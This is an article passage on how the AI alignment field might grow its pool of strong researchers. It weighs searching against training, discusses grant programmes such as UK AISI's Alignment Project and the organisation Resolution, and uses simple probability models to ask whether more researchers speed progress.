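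A searcher also has to recognise the best person. If ability and the searcher's ratings are normally distributed with correlation r, the top-rated person's expected ability is r times the expected best. With r = 0.5 and 100 people, that is about 1.25 standard deviations above average. Doubling the search to 200 people raises it to 1.37, while improving r to 0.6 with 100 people raises it to 1.5. Under a normal distribution, slightly better judgment therefore helps more than doubling the number of applicants. The case for a huge search depends on ability having a heavy tail, but if strong people are very rare, even a good test will mostly admit people who aren't strong.

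Assessing strangers also takes time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to assess a random person from the internet. This is sensible for a small team, but if everyone hires this way, researchers will consider only people they already know. That would be a serious mistake if the rarity claim is right and ability has a heavy tail.

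### If they already work in another field

If people acquire the skill in other disciplines, somebody else has already paid for their training, and headcount is limited by how many of them will move. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth suggests that the separate community of physicists he wants might form largely by itself, because people who work on the core problems want to talk to each other. He thinks more conferences and other venues of their own would speed this up. But separation would make it easier for recruits to spend months on an idea that an outsider could have told them was wrong, as Kwa's team did at MIRI.

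The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tried recruiting on a larger scale through a fund called the Alignment Project. Soon after the fund opened, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, told users of a program for checking mathematical proofs that a core aim was to get more theorists working on safety, including people new to it (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He particularly wanted experts in complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require.

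According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute's alignment fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and supported 60 with a total of £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Ben Van Roy to build a mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system.

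AISI turned down more than nine in ten applications, so getting academics to apply was probably not the main difficulty. But applying for a grant is a much smaller step than changing fields, and a professor can finish a funded project and go back to their old subject. Some of the money went to people who already worked on AI safety, and some of the projects are experimental rather than theoretical. AISI announced the awards in February 2026, so it is too early to know how many newcomers will stay.

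The fund has also stopped taking applications. At the time of the awards, the UK government promised a second round for that summer in its press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. On the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI now says a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. People who spent months preparing to enter the field through the second round may have nowhere to apply.

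ARC has recruited from mathematics and computer science on a much smaller scale. In early 2022 it had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to add one or two more. Its work on latent knowledge later led to concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and ARC began seeking people with that background even if they had never worked on alignment. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists Victor Lecomte, who did doctoral research in computational complexity at Stanford before moving to AI safety. Most of ARC's team started as visiting researchers. These appointments typically last ten weeks and let both sides see whether they suit each other.

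ARC could recruit mathematicians this way because its staff had already turned a vague worry about AI systems into problems that a mathematician could start on. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a written version of Irving's October 2025 talk, Lau, Irving and colleagues recommend that alignment researchers across the field do the same, writing their problems in the language of each discipline and explaining what each formal version leaves out. Recruiting from other fields may therefore depend on a few people who can already do this conceptual work. If so, such recruiting will add people who do mathematical work on alignment faster than it adds people who find new problems.

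Irving thinks outsiders can help with the conceptual part too. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that world-class theorists are creative at finding definitions, and he hoped enough of this skill would carry over to alignment. He thought the right definitions might be fairly shallow, in which case able newcomers could make progress within six months or a year. He has some reason to hope so, because few people have looked. Lau and colleagues put all alignment research so far at a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches. They point out that public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, rests on a few ideas, such as that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. There may be no equally simple idea to find in alignment. If Benson-Tilsen is right that the field is as far from its goal as ancient Greece was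 from the moon, a year won't be enough.

Irving has since left AISI and co-founded Resolution, an organisation for alignment theory and related experiments that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has committed $108 million to Resolution outright, and another $52 million depends on hiring success and how much computing power the research needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Irving told 80,000 Hours that the Alignment Project had been a bet on building the field, and that Resolution relies more on AI systems to do part of the research.

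Even with this money, Resolution's founders say that experienced researchers who could help start new organisations are scarce, and that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting from the same pool. Much of the initial staff came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that uses pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Moving them into one organisation may make them more productive, but it doesn't increase theory headcount. Daniel Murfet increased it by one when he gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work at Timaeus, and the transfer claim requires many more people to make similar moves.

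### Would more researchers mean faster progress?

Doubling the number of strong researchers might not solve alignment any sooner. Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that their efforts don't add up. In his view, the range of possible approaches is enormous, and most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. People with a promising intuition are rare, and each new one is likely to pursue a new direction, so their work does little to speed up anyone else's.

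He illustrated this with a deliberately crude model in which every direction leads to a solution after 30 years of study. The first solution then arrives 30 years after the first person began, however many others join.

Several people replied that most directions probably lead nowhere, and that nobody can tell which ones until somebody tries. In that case, more researchers make it more likely that at least one of them is on a path that works. If each of n directions has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

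1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, the chance that at least one direction succeeds is 40% with ten directions and 64% with twenty. In Soares's crude model p is 100%, so extra directions can't improve the odds. He seems to accept part of the reply, since he also said he hoped at least one of the new people was on to something.

Other critics doubted that every direction would take equally long. With more directions, the quickest should succeed sooner. Suppose that each one works in the end, but needs s years that nobody can shorten, followed by a random further period that averages v years and in which success is as likely to come at one moment as at any other. The expected time until the first success is

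s + v/n

With s = 10 and v = 20, a single direction takes 30 years on average, ten take 12, and twenty take 11. One commenter likewise said that a field can gain a lot from working in parallel and still need a minimum number of years.

Soares and his critics are therefore partly talking about different quantities, the time to a solution and the probability of one. In these two examples, going from ten directions to twenty saves only a year but raises the chance of success from 40% to 64%. A funder should usually want the second group of ten, unless there is too little time for anyone to finish. If the world has eight years and every direction needs at least ten years, adding researchers changes neither quantity.

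The calculation also assumes that the directions are independent, which depends partly on where the researchers come from. Twenty people from different disciplines may have close to twenty separate ideas, while twenty who learned from four mentors may share four. If each idea still has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 64% with twenty ideas to about 19% with four. Five people working on the same idea may be more likely to succeed than one, but they would have to raise its chance from 5% to about 23% to make up the difference. Training is therefore more likely than wide recruitment to produce researchers who work on the same few ideas instead of new ones.

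Another commenter argued that any rigorous approach improves the outcome somewhat if AI companies use it, and rejected the idea that one researcher's vision succeeds while the others fail. On this view, researchers should strengthen existing approaches while people with political skill persuade the companies to adopt them. Others suggested that the field compromise by starting many directions now and concentrating on the most promising ones later.

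Resolution's founders hope to get researchers with different approaches to help each other. In one of their examples, a theorist might prove that two AI systems playing the debate game perfectly would give honest answers, but the proof is no use if ordinary training never gets them to play that way. Someone who studies how networks learn could work out whether it does. If there are many such cases, researchers' work can add up even though each follows their own direction. The founders want these people in the same organisation because groups that exchange ideas only every six months would get few chances to combine them before superintelligence arrives. Their experience of AISI and Timaeus working together supports this, but nobody has tried it at the size they plan.

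It is also unclear how rare Soares's guiding intuitions are. One person who disagreed with him said that most people they talked to had their own research intuitions, but were held back by the belief that they had to fit someone else's idea of alignment research to get paid. This person thought the belief was correct for anyone without exceptional communication skills or connections. Encouragement sometimes helped, including a sticky note that said "Hero Licence". An intuition that can guide one person's work is still far from an agenda that others can assess. But if this description is accurate, a funder could get more research directions from people already in the field, without training or finding anyone.

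### What it costs to be wrong

If the field invests in training and the rarity claim turns out to be right, most of the mentors' time will be lost. In the slow version of the invented program, each group of 40 trainees spends a combined 200 years learning, and the 4 who become strong researchers would have done so anyway. The other 36 give up years of their careers, and some will be discouraged enough to leave alignment. Those who picked up experimental skills could still be useful to the many organisations that want Iterators, so their time isn't all lost.

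If the field relies on searching when it could have trained people, it loses 4 strong researchers a year in the same example. This loss is much harder to notice than failures in a training program, which can be counted, because nobody keeps a list of people who could have become strong researchers with three years of good mentoring. The field could hold a mistaken belief in searching for decades, whereas it can correct a mistaken belief in training after a few groups of trainees if someone follows up with them.

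How much risk is worth taking depends on the value of a strong researcher. Let q be the probability that training really does turn 1 person in 10 into a strong researcher who would not otherwise have become one, and suppose that otherwise it does nothing. If each trainee gives up five years of other useful work, and a strong researcher is worth V years of such work, training is worth its cost when

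0.1 × q × V > 5

q has to be above 50% if V is 100, but only above 5% if V is 1,000. People who think strong researchers are very rare often also think that a few of them could decide whether alignment succeeds. If they are right that a few could be decisive, they should support training even when they think it will probably fail. Without better evidence on both training and searching, they could reasonably answer that the same money and mentors would do more good in a search.

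Mistakes about the transfer claim probably do less harm to the people involved. An economist with a permanent post who spends two years on alignment without success still has the post. A 22-year-old who spends five years on it may have no publications and no other profession. This is a good reason to start with people who have a career to return to, though it would leave out young people whose main advantage is that they haven't yet learned to think like everyone else.

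The time available may matter more than any of this. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years but could take ten. In three years, the slow program would produce nobody and the fast one would produce 8 people. If superintelligence arrives that soon, hiring experienced researchers is the only approach likely to help much. Resolution does not currently plan to recruit or develop people who still need substantial mentoring.

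If it takes ten years instead, that policy could be harmful, because young researchers who might have learned from the best theorists will have spent those years elsewhere. Resolution's founders acknowledge this, writing that healthy sciences depend on exchange between generations to keep producing new ideas, and that such ideas will be even more valuable if AI systems can carry out the research that follows from them. They have asked for suggestions, such as postdoc-like positions for younger people with their own agendas, and are talking to organisations that focus on developing researchers. Their grant also includes a small budget for work outside Resolution, part of which could pay for such positions.
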